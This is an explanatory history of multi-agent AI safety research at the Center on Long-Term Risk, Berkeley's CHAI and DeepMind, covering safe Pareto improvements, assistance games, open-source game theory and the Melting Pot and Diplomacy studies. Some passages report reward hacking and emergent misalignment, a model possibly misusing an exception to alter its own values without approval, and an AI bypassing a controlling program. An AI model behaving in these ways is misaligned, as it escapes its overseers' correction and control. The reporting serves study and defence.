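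The agreement depends on the pretence in the last column. If the commissions could count a clash as worth 1, demanding would always be better than giving way, so both would always demand and each country would get 1. A country whose rival would otherwise have backed down would then get 1 instead of 2, and would be right to refuse the agreement.

The same idea can deflect threats, which is why it appeals to people worried about suffering. Suppose an AI that runs a hospital expects blackmail. It could hand control to a successor designed to protect the patients, but to avoid one particular pattern of lights slightly more strongly than it avoids harm to them. Researchers call avoiding the pattern a surrogate goal. A blackmailer could then win the same concessions by threatening to display the pattern, which is easier than attacking the hospital. If the AI refuses and the blackmailer carries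 out the threat, no patient suffers.

### What has to be true, and what can go wrong

Oesterheld and Conitzer made two assumptions about how the commissions behave. The first is that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that removing such options does not change how they choose among the rest. This is why the default column leaves out unarmed countries. The second is that the commissions play two games in the same way if the games differ only in their labels or in the scale of the payoffs. Each government must also be able to see the other's instructions and trust that they are binding, and its own instructions must apply only if the other government gives matching ones. Otherwise, one country could raise an army and invade the other.

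These assumptions cover what the commissions do once they have their instructions, but the governments could still respond to the removal of war by choosing different commissions. Suppose each commission would demand the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's only symmetric equilibrium. Each country then averages 0.75 without the agreement and 1 with it. If country A instead appoints a tougher commission that always demands the desert, and B's commission does not react, A still averages 0.75 without the agreement, because the extra wars cancel out the extra territory. With the agreement, A averages 1.75 and B only 0.25, which is less than the 0.75 B averaged before the agreement and A's change of commission.

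Country B will therefore want proof that the agreement has not led A to demand more. The centre considers two tests in its 2026 agenda. Under the first, A's commission must make the same demands whether or not B signs. The tough commission would pass because it always demands the desert. Under the stricter test, A must show that it would have made the same demands if it had known from the start that B would not sign. The tough commission would fail this test if A appointed it only because it expected B to sign. Researchers have not settled which test an agreement needs, and the stricter one would be very hard to apply to a company that has spent years training its AI.

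Even parties that want an agreement may deadlock over which one to choose. If several harmless outcomes could replace the war, for example, each country will prefer a different one. Oesterheld has also pointed out that the theory shows only that an agreement beats the default, not that it beats every other strategy a party could have chosen.

### Would selfish agents agree to it?

The centre's own researchers studied whether each party would want such an agreement and how the parties could settle on one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines games in which each player submits a computer program to act for them, and every program can read the others' code.

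In their example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its owner's favourite, there is no meeting and both owners get nothing.

DiGiovanni and colleagues proposed adding a step called renegotiation. Each assistant first bargains exactly as it would have without the step. If they fail to agree and both can renegotiate, each names an outcome that would be better for both. If they name the same outcome, such as the third slot, they take it; otherwise they still have no agreement.

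An owner should be willing to add this step, because it changes nothing unless both sides name the same improvement. The exception is when an opponent punishes programs for being able to renegotiate, so the proof assumes that players do not expect such punishment.

To make agreement more likely, each program can name a set of acceptable outcomes instead of just one. DiGiovanni and colleagues then proved that, under similar assumptions, each player can expect at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome, where nobody can gain without someone else losing. This minimum is what a player would get by giving in completely, which is 1 instead of nothing in the meeting example and £0.5 million for each of the two companies' negotiators at the start of this history.

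The guarantee is low because a more generous fallback would reward an opponent for bargaining harder. A program can safely accept a fallback that is no better for its opponent than giving in, since the opponent gains nothing by pushing for it. DiGiovanni and colleagues also showed that no better guarantee holds in general under their assumptions.

The proof also assumes that the programs can read each other exactly and that all the players commit at the same time. Companies will not readily publish their AI systems' code, and reading a large neural network's weights does not reveal what it will do. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) is about promises that others can check afterwards, which may be easier to arrange. The centre has also found a weakness in the paper's second algorithm, which offers its fallback even to an opponent that has bargained harder because of the offer. The centre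 thinks this will be easy to fix but has not yet formally confirmed the fix.

### When there is no harmless substitute

The desert agreement works because the countries have options they would never normally use, such as going unarmed. Many games have no such options. The two companies' negotiators can only hold firm or give way, and either may be the right choice, so Oesterheld and Conitzer's original method cannot help them.

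Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, found ways round this that use money. In the most surprising one, an outsider bets on the result of the bargaining. Before it starts, the two companies could sell the outsider the right to a payment of £2 million if the result is deadlock. Their negotiators then bargain as usual. If they deadlock, the companies do the deal anyway and pay the full £2 million to the outsider, so each still gets nothing from the deal. Otherwise, the companies divide the profits as negotiated.

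If the chance of deadlock is one in four, that right is worth £0.5 million. The companies split the price, which raises each one's average from £0.75 million to £1 million, the same as if they never deadlocked. Each result still pays the same apart from a fixed sum, so the negotiators have no reason to play differently. The companies receive money at the start and pay out if there is a deadlock, like insurance in reverse. The outsider takes an ordinary gamble. The outsider must have no influence over the negotiators, and the price must stay secret until they finish, since it would reveal how likely the outsider thinks a deadlock is.

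Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested methods that don't involve an outsider on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Letting players pay each other made safe improvements much more common and more valuable than under earlier methods. But it tended to make choosing between improvements harder, because every payment to one player comes from the other. Random payoffs also represent real disputes poorly, since real disputes often have an obvious worst outcome that both sides want to avoid.

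Of the two authors, Oesterheld advises the centre and Nathaniel Sauerberg was a summer fellow there in 2022. Universities are now developing the theory as well, though largely through people who have worked with the centre.

### Growth, then a shortfall

At the end of 2021 the Center on Long-Term Risk moved its work from the Effective Altruism Foundation to an independent British charity. By early 2022 it had grown to the equivalent of about fourteen full-time employees. Clifton led a group of seven people working on the causes of conflict.

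That year the group moved from explaining conflict to assessing ways to prevent it, including surrogate goals. It also began testing language models and was preparing what it called the first cooperative AI dataset for evaluating them.

In its 2022 review, the centre admitted that it had not shared a large majority of the group's research from that year with its intended readers. A series of posts on when technical work can reduce conflict "didn't get much engagement". The review also included an endorsement from Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety organisation. He was glad that someone was doing the centre's job, but thought it spent effort on "obvious dead-ends".

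The same review reported a funding shortfall, which the centre attributed to unspecified "recent events". It cut its planned budget for 2023 by 30%, and staff took voluntary pay cuts. These and other savings gave it enough money for six months.

| Amount sought | How long the money would last | What else it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| $750,000 | 9 months | Time to seek a large grant |
| $2.17 million | 12 months | Reversing some of the cuts |
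| $3.18 million | 15 months | A slightly larger team |

The smallest request would have paid for three more months, which implies spending of about $250,000 a month even after the cuts.

### Why Clifton stepped down

Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk in January 2025. In the center's announcement, Clifton wrote of becoming increasingly convinced that "we are clueless" about whether efforts to reduce s-risks reduce or increase expected suffering. The three other members of the conceptual research team, Anthony DiGiovanni, Anni Leskelä and Nicolas Macé, had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not.

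Cluelessness in this sense is more than ordinary uncertainty. Suppose a project on AI bargaining would prevent 10 units of suffering by making wars less likely, but might also cause anything from 2 to 30 units by making threats more credible and so more common. The net effect could be anything from 8 units less suffering to 20 units more. If the evidence doesn't favour any point in that range over another, it would be arbitrary to take the middle and conclude that the project does harm. On Clifton's view, nobody can say whether such a project is good or bad.

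Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, who took over, accepted much of this. They agreed that long-term consequences are hard to predict and that they were probably unaware of many important considerations. They added that s-risks are unlikely in absolute terms, which makes it harder to know whether an action reduces them. They were still convinced that the work should continue, but they did not give a detailed rebuttal in the announcement.

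Doing nothing also has unpredictable effects, but that isn't a reason to choose s-risk research over other work. A reader of the announcement suggested ignoring any effects more than about a century away. That would make the problem much smaller, but it would also remove most of the reason for having a centre on long-term risk.

Clifton began working part-time at Macroscopic Ventures and led its grant-making on animal welfare. Clifton thought this work was more likely to be worthwhile, but that the same argument might apply to it too.

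The argument explains why Clifton left but not why the centre changed subject, since it applies to research on language models as much as to research on bargaining. But it did influence the centre's later work. In 2025 its conceptual researchers developed ways to judge whether an intervention is likely to backfire, which they called "strategic readiness". Concern about backfiring also helps explain why the centre kept working on safe Pareto improvements. If each side's demands stay the same, such an agreement should neither make conflict more likely nor make anyone easier to exploit. DiGiovanni, who had come to share Clifton's doubts, stayed and now leads that work.

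Taylor became interim research director and planned to spend four months exploring other options before deciding whether to stay longer. She left at the end of August 2025 to join the research organisation Forethought. She explained in *Summer Update 2025* (Taylor, 2025) that she expected to do more good on other long-term problems, largely because she did not share the centre's suffering-focused ethics.

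The centre thus lost two research leaders in eight months, and neither cited a loss of interest in multi-agent problems. Cook stayed on as managing director, and Niels Warncke took charge of the experiments.

### The turn to personas

The Center on Long-Term Risk chose its new subject partly for its audience. Its *2025 Plans* said that many promising ways to reduce s-risks depend on AI companies, government safety institutes and other safety researchers. The centre therefore wanted experiments on language models that these groups would understand and value, and hoped to be known as a leader in one area by the end of the year.

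The centre considered three areas: how models develop "personas" (sets of character traits that tend to go together), how models behave in long interactions with each other, including negotiations, and how to make AI useful for research on strategy. It said it would choose based on tractability, fit with the team and opportunities to work with others.

The centre chose personas over the second option, which would have continued its 2021 plan with newer technology. It already had an advantage in personas because Warncke was a lead author of the original paper on emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model to do one narrow bad thing, such as writing insecure code, makes it malicious in general.

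The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reported follow-up work by OpenAI, Anthropic and many others. The centre's researchers also helped show that training on examples of reward hacking, or gaming the measure of success, can have the same effect. They led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting. If the training examples contain insecure code, for instance, the researchers add an instruction asking for it. The model then tends to learn to write such code when asked, instead of becoming malicious in general. Anthropic found that the technique could prevent the wider misbehaviour caused by reward hacking.

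This is much clearer evidence that others used the centre's work than the conflict research had produced by 2022. It supports the centre's stated reason for the change, because AI companies took an interest in the new work within a year. But the companies already had their own reasons to study why training makes models misbehave. Their interest does not show that the work reduces s-risks, or that they would have ignored good experiments on negotiation.

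One project did link personas to conflict. With grants from the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute, the centre investigated whether training a model on games of pure conflict makes it spiteful in other settings. In such games, whatever hurts one player helps the other. A model that learnt to value the harm for its own sake would be dangerous in a negotiation, because it might prefer deadlock to a deal that helped the other side. The centre had not published the results by the end of 2025.

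### The appeal to AI companies

The centre sought $400,000 for 2026 to meet its target budget and keep a year's spending in reserve. It wanted to pay for computing and to hire one to three researchers for the persona work, one for strategic readiness, and a community coordinator.

The centre also planned to turn its work on safe Pareto improvements into practical requests to AI companies, and held a workshop on these proposals in February 2026. Outside participants told it to clarify the theory further and to test models for clearly bad behaviour. It included both in the agenda it published in April.

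The centre thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without any prompting, and it is not asking companies to build surrogate goals into their models now. But it worries that early decisions could make safe Pareto improvements impossible. For example, a developer might sensibly forbid its AI to change its own values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, even to limit further suffering. The centre suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult a human.

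That example also shows how hard it will be to persuade developers to adopt the proposals. A developer would have to weigh a benefit that arises only in a very unlikely disaster against the risk that an AI would misuse the exception, perhaps by wrongly deciding that nobody was available to ask. The centre considers that risk minimal if the exception is narrow. A safety team might disagree, since current methods can't guarantee that a model will interpret an exception as its developers intended.

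Another proposal, which would take less effort, is to include good explanations of safe Pareto improvements in models' training data. The centre is also testing whether current models recommend rash commitments that would rule out such agreements later. It has found that models are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even when given plenty of background material. It is building a benchmark to track their progress, so that it can hand some of the research over to them when they are good enough.

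The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* described progress on this agenda as "bottlenecked by our very limited capacity". The centre planned a four-week online course for August, taking five to seven hours a week, and hoped to recruit researchers from it.

### How much multi-agent work is left?

In 2022, seven people at the Center on Long-Term Risk worked on conflict. In November 2026 the center listed nine staff, six of them researchers. Four of the researchers did experiments on language models, DiGiovanni led the work on safe Pareto improvements, and the sixth had broader interests in AI risk and strategy. Of that summer's eight fellows, six worked on personas and one on safe Pareto improvements.

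By this measure the centre has largely left multi-agent safety, since a spiteful model is unsafe even when it isn't interacting with other AI systems. Studying spite may still prevent conflicts, because spiteful negotiators would find it harder to make a deal. But it would not have helped the two companies' negotiators, which were not spiteful. The centre's research agendas no longer include the plan to build a field around bargaining between learning agents.

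The Center on Long-Term Risk's purpose has changed much less. Malevolence was already its second focus in 2021, and its persona research is returning to that subject. In 2026 the centre decided to concentrate on malevolent personas, and it now lists spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness as examples of the traits it studies. It still works on both dangers it named in 2021, AI systems that want to cause suffering and AI systems that cause it while bargaining, but it has moved most of its researchers from bargaining to malevolence.

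## How much multi-agent work came out of the Center for Human-Compatible AI?

The Center for Human-Compatible AI, at the University of California, Berkeley, produced some influential work on multi-agent problems, but they were never its main subject. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, founded the centre in 2016 to study how people can keep control of machines that make decisions at least as well as they do.

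Most AI systems pursue a fixed goal that their designers wrote down, and Russell thinks designers will usually get that goal wrong. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2020) described an alternative called an assistance game. The machine's only aim is to help a person get what they want. It starts out unsure what that is and learns from what the person does. Such a machine has a reason to let the person switch it off, because the person probably has information it lacks.

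The basic assistance game has one person and one machine. Russell wrote that it can also represent humanity and all its machines if each group counts as a single party. The multi-agent work began with cases where that simplification fails.

### Size, money and share of the work

In September 2020 the centre had nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, about 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers and five staff. Most were at Berkeley, with smaller groups at Michigan and Cornell. *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) repeated these figures word for word, so they may have been out of date by then. In the year to April 2023 the centre gained three postdocs, four affiliates and two graduate students, and four students finished their doctorates (Russell, 2023, *Progress Report*).

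The centre relies mainly on gifts. It opened in August 2016 with $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. By June 2022, Open Philanthropy had given over $17.1 million, according to EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given nearly $780,000 and Effective Altruism Funds over $120,000, so Open Philanthropy provided about 95% of the money from these three sources.

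Roughly 11% of the entries on the centre's publication list, CHAI's *Research*, concern several agents. The list stops in 2023 and has about 840 entries, including some duplicates, and the centre files 92 of them under "Multi-agent perspectives and applications". Adding the dozen or so papers under other headings whose titles clearly refer to several agents or principals would raise the share to about 12%.

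Even 11% overstates how much the centre did for multi-agent safety. Half of the 92 papers are by Michael Wellman at Michigan or Joseph Halpern at Cornell. Wellman had studied markets and game theory for decades, and many of his papers on the list are about financial trading. Several of Halpern's are about how networked computers can agree when some of them fail. Both would probably have done much of this work without the centre. Russell co-wrote only six of the 92, five of them with Andrew Critch.

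### Cooking with a stranger

The centre's best-known experiments on cooperation are missing from the 92 because the centre files them under human-robot cooperation. The experiments use a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, pour it into a dish and carry it to a counter. They earn the same points for each soup and have to keep out of each other's way.

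Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, asked whether an AI trained by playing with copies of itself, known as self-play, would also play a cooking game well with people. Self-play had already produced champions at chess and Go. An opponent's mistakes in those games can only help a player who has learnt to play perfectly, but when two players cook together, an unexpected action by one can prevent both from making the soup.

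Suppose the kitchen is a ring-shaped corridor too narrow for two cooks to pass. They deliver ten soups if they walk the same way and none if they don't. Two copies of an agent that has learnt to walk anticlockwise will always deliver ten. But if 80% of people walk clockwise, that agent will average only two soups with a human partner. An agent trained with a model of human play will learn to walk clockwise and average eight.

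Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens and trained a model to imitate them. They then trained agents with this model as their partner, and compared them with agents trained by self-play and agents trained in a group of other learning agents. They tested the agents first with a second imitation model, built from recordings not used in training, and then with real people.

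Self-play agents did far better with copies of themselves than with people. Agents trained with a crude model of human behaviour generally scored higher with people than either alternative, though the advantage varied from kitchen to kitchen.

In 2021, work at DeepMind suggested that human data was not essential. Researchers trained an agent with a wide variety of artificial partners, including some that had not finished learning, and it scored higher when paired with people than an agent trained with a human model did. Variety among partners therefore seems to matter at least as much as their resemblance to humans.

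In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) wrote tests for awkward situations that a partner might create. The tests revealed strengths and weaknesses that the average score generally did not.

Niklas Lauffer, a doctoral student at Berkeley, continued this line of work. *Who Needs to Know?* (Lauffer et al., 2023) studies which facts about a partner an agent can safely ignore. For example, a driver has to know which side of the road other people use, but not exactly how they accelerate. Lauffer and his colleagues wrote an algorithm that separates the two kinds of fact, and they tested it in Overcooked.

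Lauffer, Russell and others returned to the problem of unfamiliar partners in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025). One way to make an agent robust is to train it with a partner that looks for its weaknesses. This works in chess, but in a cooking game the partner can ruin the score just by blocking the door, which teaches the agent nothing. The paper's method restricts the partner to behaviour that would be best with some possible teammate. This excludes blocking the door, which helps no one, but allows walking anticlockwise, which is the right choice with a teammate who does the same.

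This work helps avoid accidents between agents that want the same thing. But it leaves out mixed-motive settings, which were a concern in the 2020 agendas, because neither cook can gain at the other's expense.

### One robot, several teachers

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that has to serve several people whose interests conflict. The people first do some work themselves, which shows the robot what they like. The robot then does whatever it estimates will bring them the most value in total.

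An invented example shows the difficulty. Ann and Ben share a garden and a robot. They each grow one crop for themselves first, while the robot watches. The robot then spends ten days growing a single crop for both of them. The table shows what a day's work on each crop is worth.

| | Tomatoes | Beans | Carrots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Ben | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 8 |

If Ann honestly grows tomatoes and Ben grows carrots, the robot works out their preferences correctly and grows carrots. But suppose it believes that anyone who grows beans values beans at 6 and the other crops at nothing. If Ann grows beans, the robot will think beans are worth 9 in total and carrots only 5, so it will grow beans.

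Ann gets 4 a day from the robot's beans instead of 3 from its carrots, a gain of 10 over the ten days. She loses 2 for each day she keeps up the pretence by working on beans instead of tomatoes. If she works for three days, she gains 4 overall and Ben loses 20. If she works for six days, she loses 12 by pretending, so it is no longer worthwhile.

Gibbard's theorem, a result from voting theory, implies that no simple change to the robot's rule will solve this in general. If a procedure doesn't involve chance, has at least three possible outcomes and doesn't let one person dictate the result, someone will sometimes have a reason to act strategically. In a second paper that year, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues showed that this problem can be avoided if people earn a large enough share of the rewards through their own work. Each person then does best by working honestly, whatever the others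 do.

This protection weakens as machines become more useful. If the robot worked for 100 days, honesty would be in Ann's interest only if she worked for more than 50. A powerful AI would do nearly all the work, so people would have little to lose by misleading it.

An earlier project dealt with an AI whose owners disagree about facts. Russell presented it as a way to help people share control of powerful AI and so avoid an arms race. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), Desai, Critch and Russell showed that an efficient agreement should give more weight over time to the wishes of whichever owner makes better predictions. Suppose two owners start with equal weight, and one puts the chance of rain at 80% while the other puts it at 40%. If it rains, the first owner's wishes should count twice as much as the second's.

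Both owners would accept this rule in advance because each expects to be right. But after ten rainy days with the same forecasts, the first owner's wishes would count 1,024 times as much as the second's. The second owner would then badly want to break the agreement, so the rule needs the sort of binding commitment the Center on Long-Term Risk was studying.

Having several teachers became a practical problem once companies began training language models on many people's judgements. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed that the usual training method works like a vote. Suppose 60 people value answer A 1 point more than answer B, while 40 people value B 10 points more than A. B is better by 340 points in total, but A wins the comparisons by 60 to 40. People comparing answers therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences, as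 Ann did.

### Programs that read each other's code

Critch specialised in open-source game theory, which studies games between programs that can read each other's code. The main example is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, in which ordinary players do better by defecting, whatever the other player does.

A program can be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself. Two copies would then cooperate safely, but a single extra space in one program's code would make them both defect. Critch studied a more flexible program, which searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds a proof within a fixed length limit and defects otherwise.

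Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each will do so only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The argument uses a sentence, S, that refers to itself: "If there is a proof of S, both programs cooperate."

1. Suppose there is a proof of S. Checking a proof is mechanical, so it is also possible to prove that this proof exists.
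2. Putting S together with the fact that it has a proof gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. Each program finds that proof when it searches, so both cooperate.
4. The first three steps show that if there is a proof of S, both programs cooperate. That is exactly what S states, so these steps are themselves a proof of S.
5. S therefore has a proof, and both programs cooperate.

Löb's theorem places no limit on the length of proofs, but real programs eventually have to stop searching. Critch proved in 2019 that the argument still works for programs with limited resources, provided they can search far enough. He began this work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and finished it at Berkeley.

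The program is also hard to exploit. Against an opponent that always defects, it finds no proof that the opponent will cooperate, so it defects too. The two programs don't have to be identical, as long as each can prove what it needs to about the other.

In *Cooperative and Uncooperative Institution Designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) considered a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two copies of this program both defect, even though it looks more trusting. The argument is the same as before, with "defect" in place of "cooperate": if there were a proof that they defect, they would find it and defect, so by Löb's theorem there is one. The paper also listed ten open problems.

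A company could not use this method as it stands on a modern AI system. Nobody knows how to prove that a large neural network will cooperate, and searching through every proof up to a useful length would take far too long. In 2020 Russell suggested that agents could instead supply proofs of particular properties for others to check. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A small, simple program that controls what a larger AI can agree to might supply such a proof, but this would work only if the larger AI could not bypass the program.

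Critch and Russell also worked on teams of identical agents, in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima Are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022). Suppose two copies of a robot each choose one of two jobs and score a point only if they choose different ones. If both must follow the same strategy, the best they can do is choose at random, which succeeds half the time. Neither robot can improve on this by changing its strategy alone. The paper proved that this is generally true of such teams, even when training finds only a strategy that is better than similar ones. But the robots would succeed every time if one always took the first job and the other always took the second, so this kind of stability does not guarantee a good result.

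### Who is responsible?

In 2023 Critch and Russell turned from games to classifying the ways AI could harm society as a whole. *TASRA* (a taxonomy and analysis of societal-scale risks from AI) sorts these harms by who is responsible, whether those people act together, and whether they intend harm.

| Who is responsible | Type of risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No single group | Diffusion of responsibility | Many firms automate until nobody can stop the combined result |
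| A group that expected little effect | Bigger than expected | A research prototype escapes or finds an unexpected use |
| A group that expected a large, good effect | Worse than expected | A popular product causes problems and solves them only for its users |
| A group that knows of the harm and allows it | Wilful indifference | A company accepts pollution as a side effect of profit |
| Criminals | Criminal weaponisation | Terrorists build AI to attack people |
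| Governments | State weaponisation | An army uses AI in a war |

The first type is most clearly about multi-agent safety. The paper illustrates it with a "production web" of automated companies that trade with each other and gradually stop serving people. This is an earlier version of the danger Critch later called industrial dehumanisation.

Sorting risks by responsibility is useful because it affects the remedy. A court can punish a company that knowingly causes harm, but it can do much less when a thousand companies each contribute a little and none could have prevented the result. Sorting risks this way does not make the production web scenario any more likely, though, and the objections to Critch's later argument apply to that scenario too.

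### A plan that relied on a few people

Multi-agent work was part of the centre's stated programme. In 2020 Russell wrote that interactions between independent AI systems were a major and understudied source of risk, and would be "a significant part of the future research agenda". The plans included assistance games with many people and many machines. They also included two approaches to cooperation between AI systems, Critch's open-source game theory and Michael Dennis's work on agents whose beliefs take account of how others choose their strategies.

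Russell repeated the promise in 2022, and in 2023 he listed multi-agent cooperation among the centre's five research areas. By then, neither of the two people named in the plan worked there full-time. Critch was running Encultured AI, and Dennis had finished his doctorate and joined DeepMind. CHAI's *Our People* page still lists Critch as a part-time research scientist who spends most of his time on the company.

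The effect shows in the publication list. All five multi-agent papers that Russell wrote with Critch date from 2022 or earlier, and the sixth multi-agent paper is Lauffer's. *TASRA* came out in 2023, but it surveys risks rather than continuing the game theory. If the centre had treated cooperation between AI systems as a lasting programme, it would probably have recruited someone to take over Critch's part.

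There is little sign of multi-agent work from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). *Our People* lists seven research fellows, and none of their descriptions mentions bargaining or conflict between AI systems. The list may be incomplete, since it still describes one professor's July 2018 move to Princeton as upcoming. The closest match is Khanh Nguyen, who works on AI agents that communicate and collaborate with people. According to CHAI, Nguyen and three colleagues built a benchmark for deciding when an agent should act alone and when it should ask an expert for help. This is a form of coordination, but the agent and the expert share a goal.

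Former members took some of the research elsewhere. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had helped develop assistance games, became a professor at MIT and co-wrote a 2022 paper on how formal contracts can help learning agents overcome social dilemmas. At Carnegie Mellon, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, who had worked with Critch and Russell on identical agents, used money from the Cooperative AI Foundation to continue studying games between programs. Anca Dragan, a senior researcher on the Overcooked experiments, went to lead AI safety work at Google DeepMind.

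Work on how one AI should serve many people has lasted better at Berkeley, perhaps because it fits the centre's original subject. The problem arises even with a single AI, and every company that trains a chatbot on people's ratings already faces it. In 2024 Russell and his student Rachel Freedman wrote *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* with Conitzer, Emanuel Tewolde and others. They argued that developers should choose deliberately whose judgements to collect and how to combine them, using what economists and philosophers have learnt about voting.

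## What did DeepMind build for studying cooperation among AI agents?

DeepMind built two main tools for studying cooperation among AI agents. Melting Pot (2021) is a collection of simple video games that tests how agents get on with partners they have never met. Concordia (2023) simulates social situations in text, with language models playing the characters. DeepMind's researchers also used the board game Diplomacy to study what happens when AI agents can break their agreements.

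Much of this work came from people who had co-written *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. Joel Leibo was the lead author on Melting Pot and co-wrote both of the main Concordia papers. Thore Graepel worked on Melting Pot and, with Yoram Bachrach and Kevin McKee, on the Diplomacy study. Allan Dafoe, the lead author on *Open Problems*, later joined DeepMind but did not co-write any of these papers.

### Melting Pot

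Agents that train together can become too used to each other, like the cooks in the Berkeley experiments who always walked anticlockwise. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) wanted to measure how such agents would do with agents they hadn't trained with. They gave the example of a self-driving car company, which can't know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority or most of the traffic, so the cars have to drive well in both cases.

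A Melting Pot test works like this:

1. Researchers train a group of agents together in one of the games. Nobody tells the agents the rules. They see a small picture of their surroundings and learn from the rewards they receive. In DeepMind's own experiments each agent trained for a billion steps, or about a million rounds of a typical game.
2. DeepMind has separately trained other agents, known as bots, to have particular habits, such as always cheating or always helping. The agents in the test have never met these bots.
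3. The test puts some of the trained agents into the same game with some of the bots. Nobody learns anything further at this stage.
4. The score is the average reward of the trained agents. The bots' rewards don't count.

As in the foundation's Concordia Contest, the trained agents are in the majority in some tests and in the minority in others. A third kind of test, with no bots and only copies of a single trained agent, is meant to show what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

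A new test needs only new bots, which is much less work than designing a new game. The first version had 21 games and about 85 tests. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to over 50 games and over 250 tests.

### Who will clean the river?

One of the games, Clean Up, has seven players, an orchard and a river. Players earn a point for each apple they eat. The river gets steadily dirtier, and if it gets too dirty the apples stop growing. Any player can clean it, but only by leaving the orchard while the others go on eating.

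Leibo and colleagues trained selfish agents to maximise their own reward and "prosocial" agents to maximise the group's average reward. The table shows the average number of apples per trained agent for the training method that did best in this game.

| Who is playing | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents |
|---|---|---|
| Seven agents that trained together | 0.0 | 188.6 |
| Four trained agents and three bots that only eat | 0.0 | 28.4 |
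| Seven copies of one trained agent | 0.9 | 13.5 |
| Three trained agents and four bots that mostly clean | 280.5 | 354.5 |

The selfish agents didn't keep the river clean, so they had no apples unless bots did the cleaning. The prosocial agents did well together, but their score fell by 85% when three of the seven players were bots that ate apples but never cleaned, partly because the bots took some of the apples.

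The third row suggests another reason. The prosocial agents had probably divided up the work, with some cleaning and others eating, so seven copies of one agent would either leave the river dirty or leave the apples on the trees. The test with three bots has a similar problem because it picks the four trained agents at random and can pick the same one twice. If two of the original seven had become cleaners, for example, about a quarter of the groups of four would have no cleaner.

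This weakness would have stayed hidden if the researchers had looked only at how the agents did in training.

### Did selfish training work better?

Leibo and colleagues found that prosocial agents generally scored lower than selfish ones when playing with strangers, except in the game Clean Up.

Prosocial agents did badly with some partners in a game based on the stag hunt, for instance. Two players who both hunt a stag get 4 each, but a player who hunts a stag alone gets nothing. A player who hunts a hare always gets 2. With one of the three training methods, prosocial agents scored 41.6 when they played with each other, compared with 29.5 for selfish agents. But when one trained agent joined seven bots that hunted hares, the prosocial agents averaged only 2.4 and the selfish ones 26.4. The prosocial agents presumably kept hunting stags alone.

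That can't be the whole explanation, because the prosocial agents also did worse among seven bots that hunted stags (16.4 against 34.1). They had probably learnt habits that worked only when they played with each other.

In the larger 2022 version, Agapiou and colleagues again found that selfish agents did better overall, but this time prosocial agents did best in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. The simplest training method also went from last place to first, most likely because the researchers had added a component that better handles rewards of very different sizes. So these experiments don't show that selfish training generally makes agents better at dealing with strangers.

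A high score also doesn't mean that an agent is cooperative. In one test, a trained agent joins seven bots that always cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, and it scores well by cheating them. Selfish agents trained with a standard method scored 30.9, and prosocial ones scored 5.7. Leibo and colleagues suggested also measuring how much reward the bots receive, and the prosocial agents did better on average by that measure. It is often more useful for judging safety because it shows how an AI system affects others, but it was not the main score.

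Some scores are misleading for other reasons. In one test based on the Berkeley cooking game, an agent that moved at random beat every trained agent, because it stayed out of the way of the bots, which cooked well.

Researchers have continued to use Melting Pot, including in the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2023 contest. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) used six of the games for a harder problem, training agents in five and testing them in the sixth, where both the game and the partners were unfamiliar.

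### Promises in Diplomacy

The agents in Melting Pot could not talk, so they could not make promises. Promises are central to Diplomacy, a game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and all move at the same time. An army often needs another player's support to advance, so before each move players make deals that the rules do not oblige them to keep.

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) started with agents that already played well without communicating and gave them two ways to make deals. The first let two agents agree not to attack each other on the next turn. The second let them agree on exactly what each would do.

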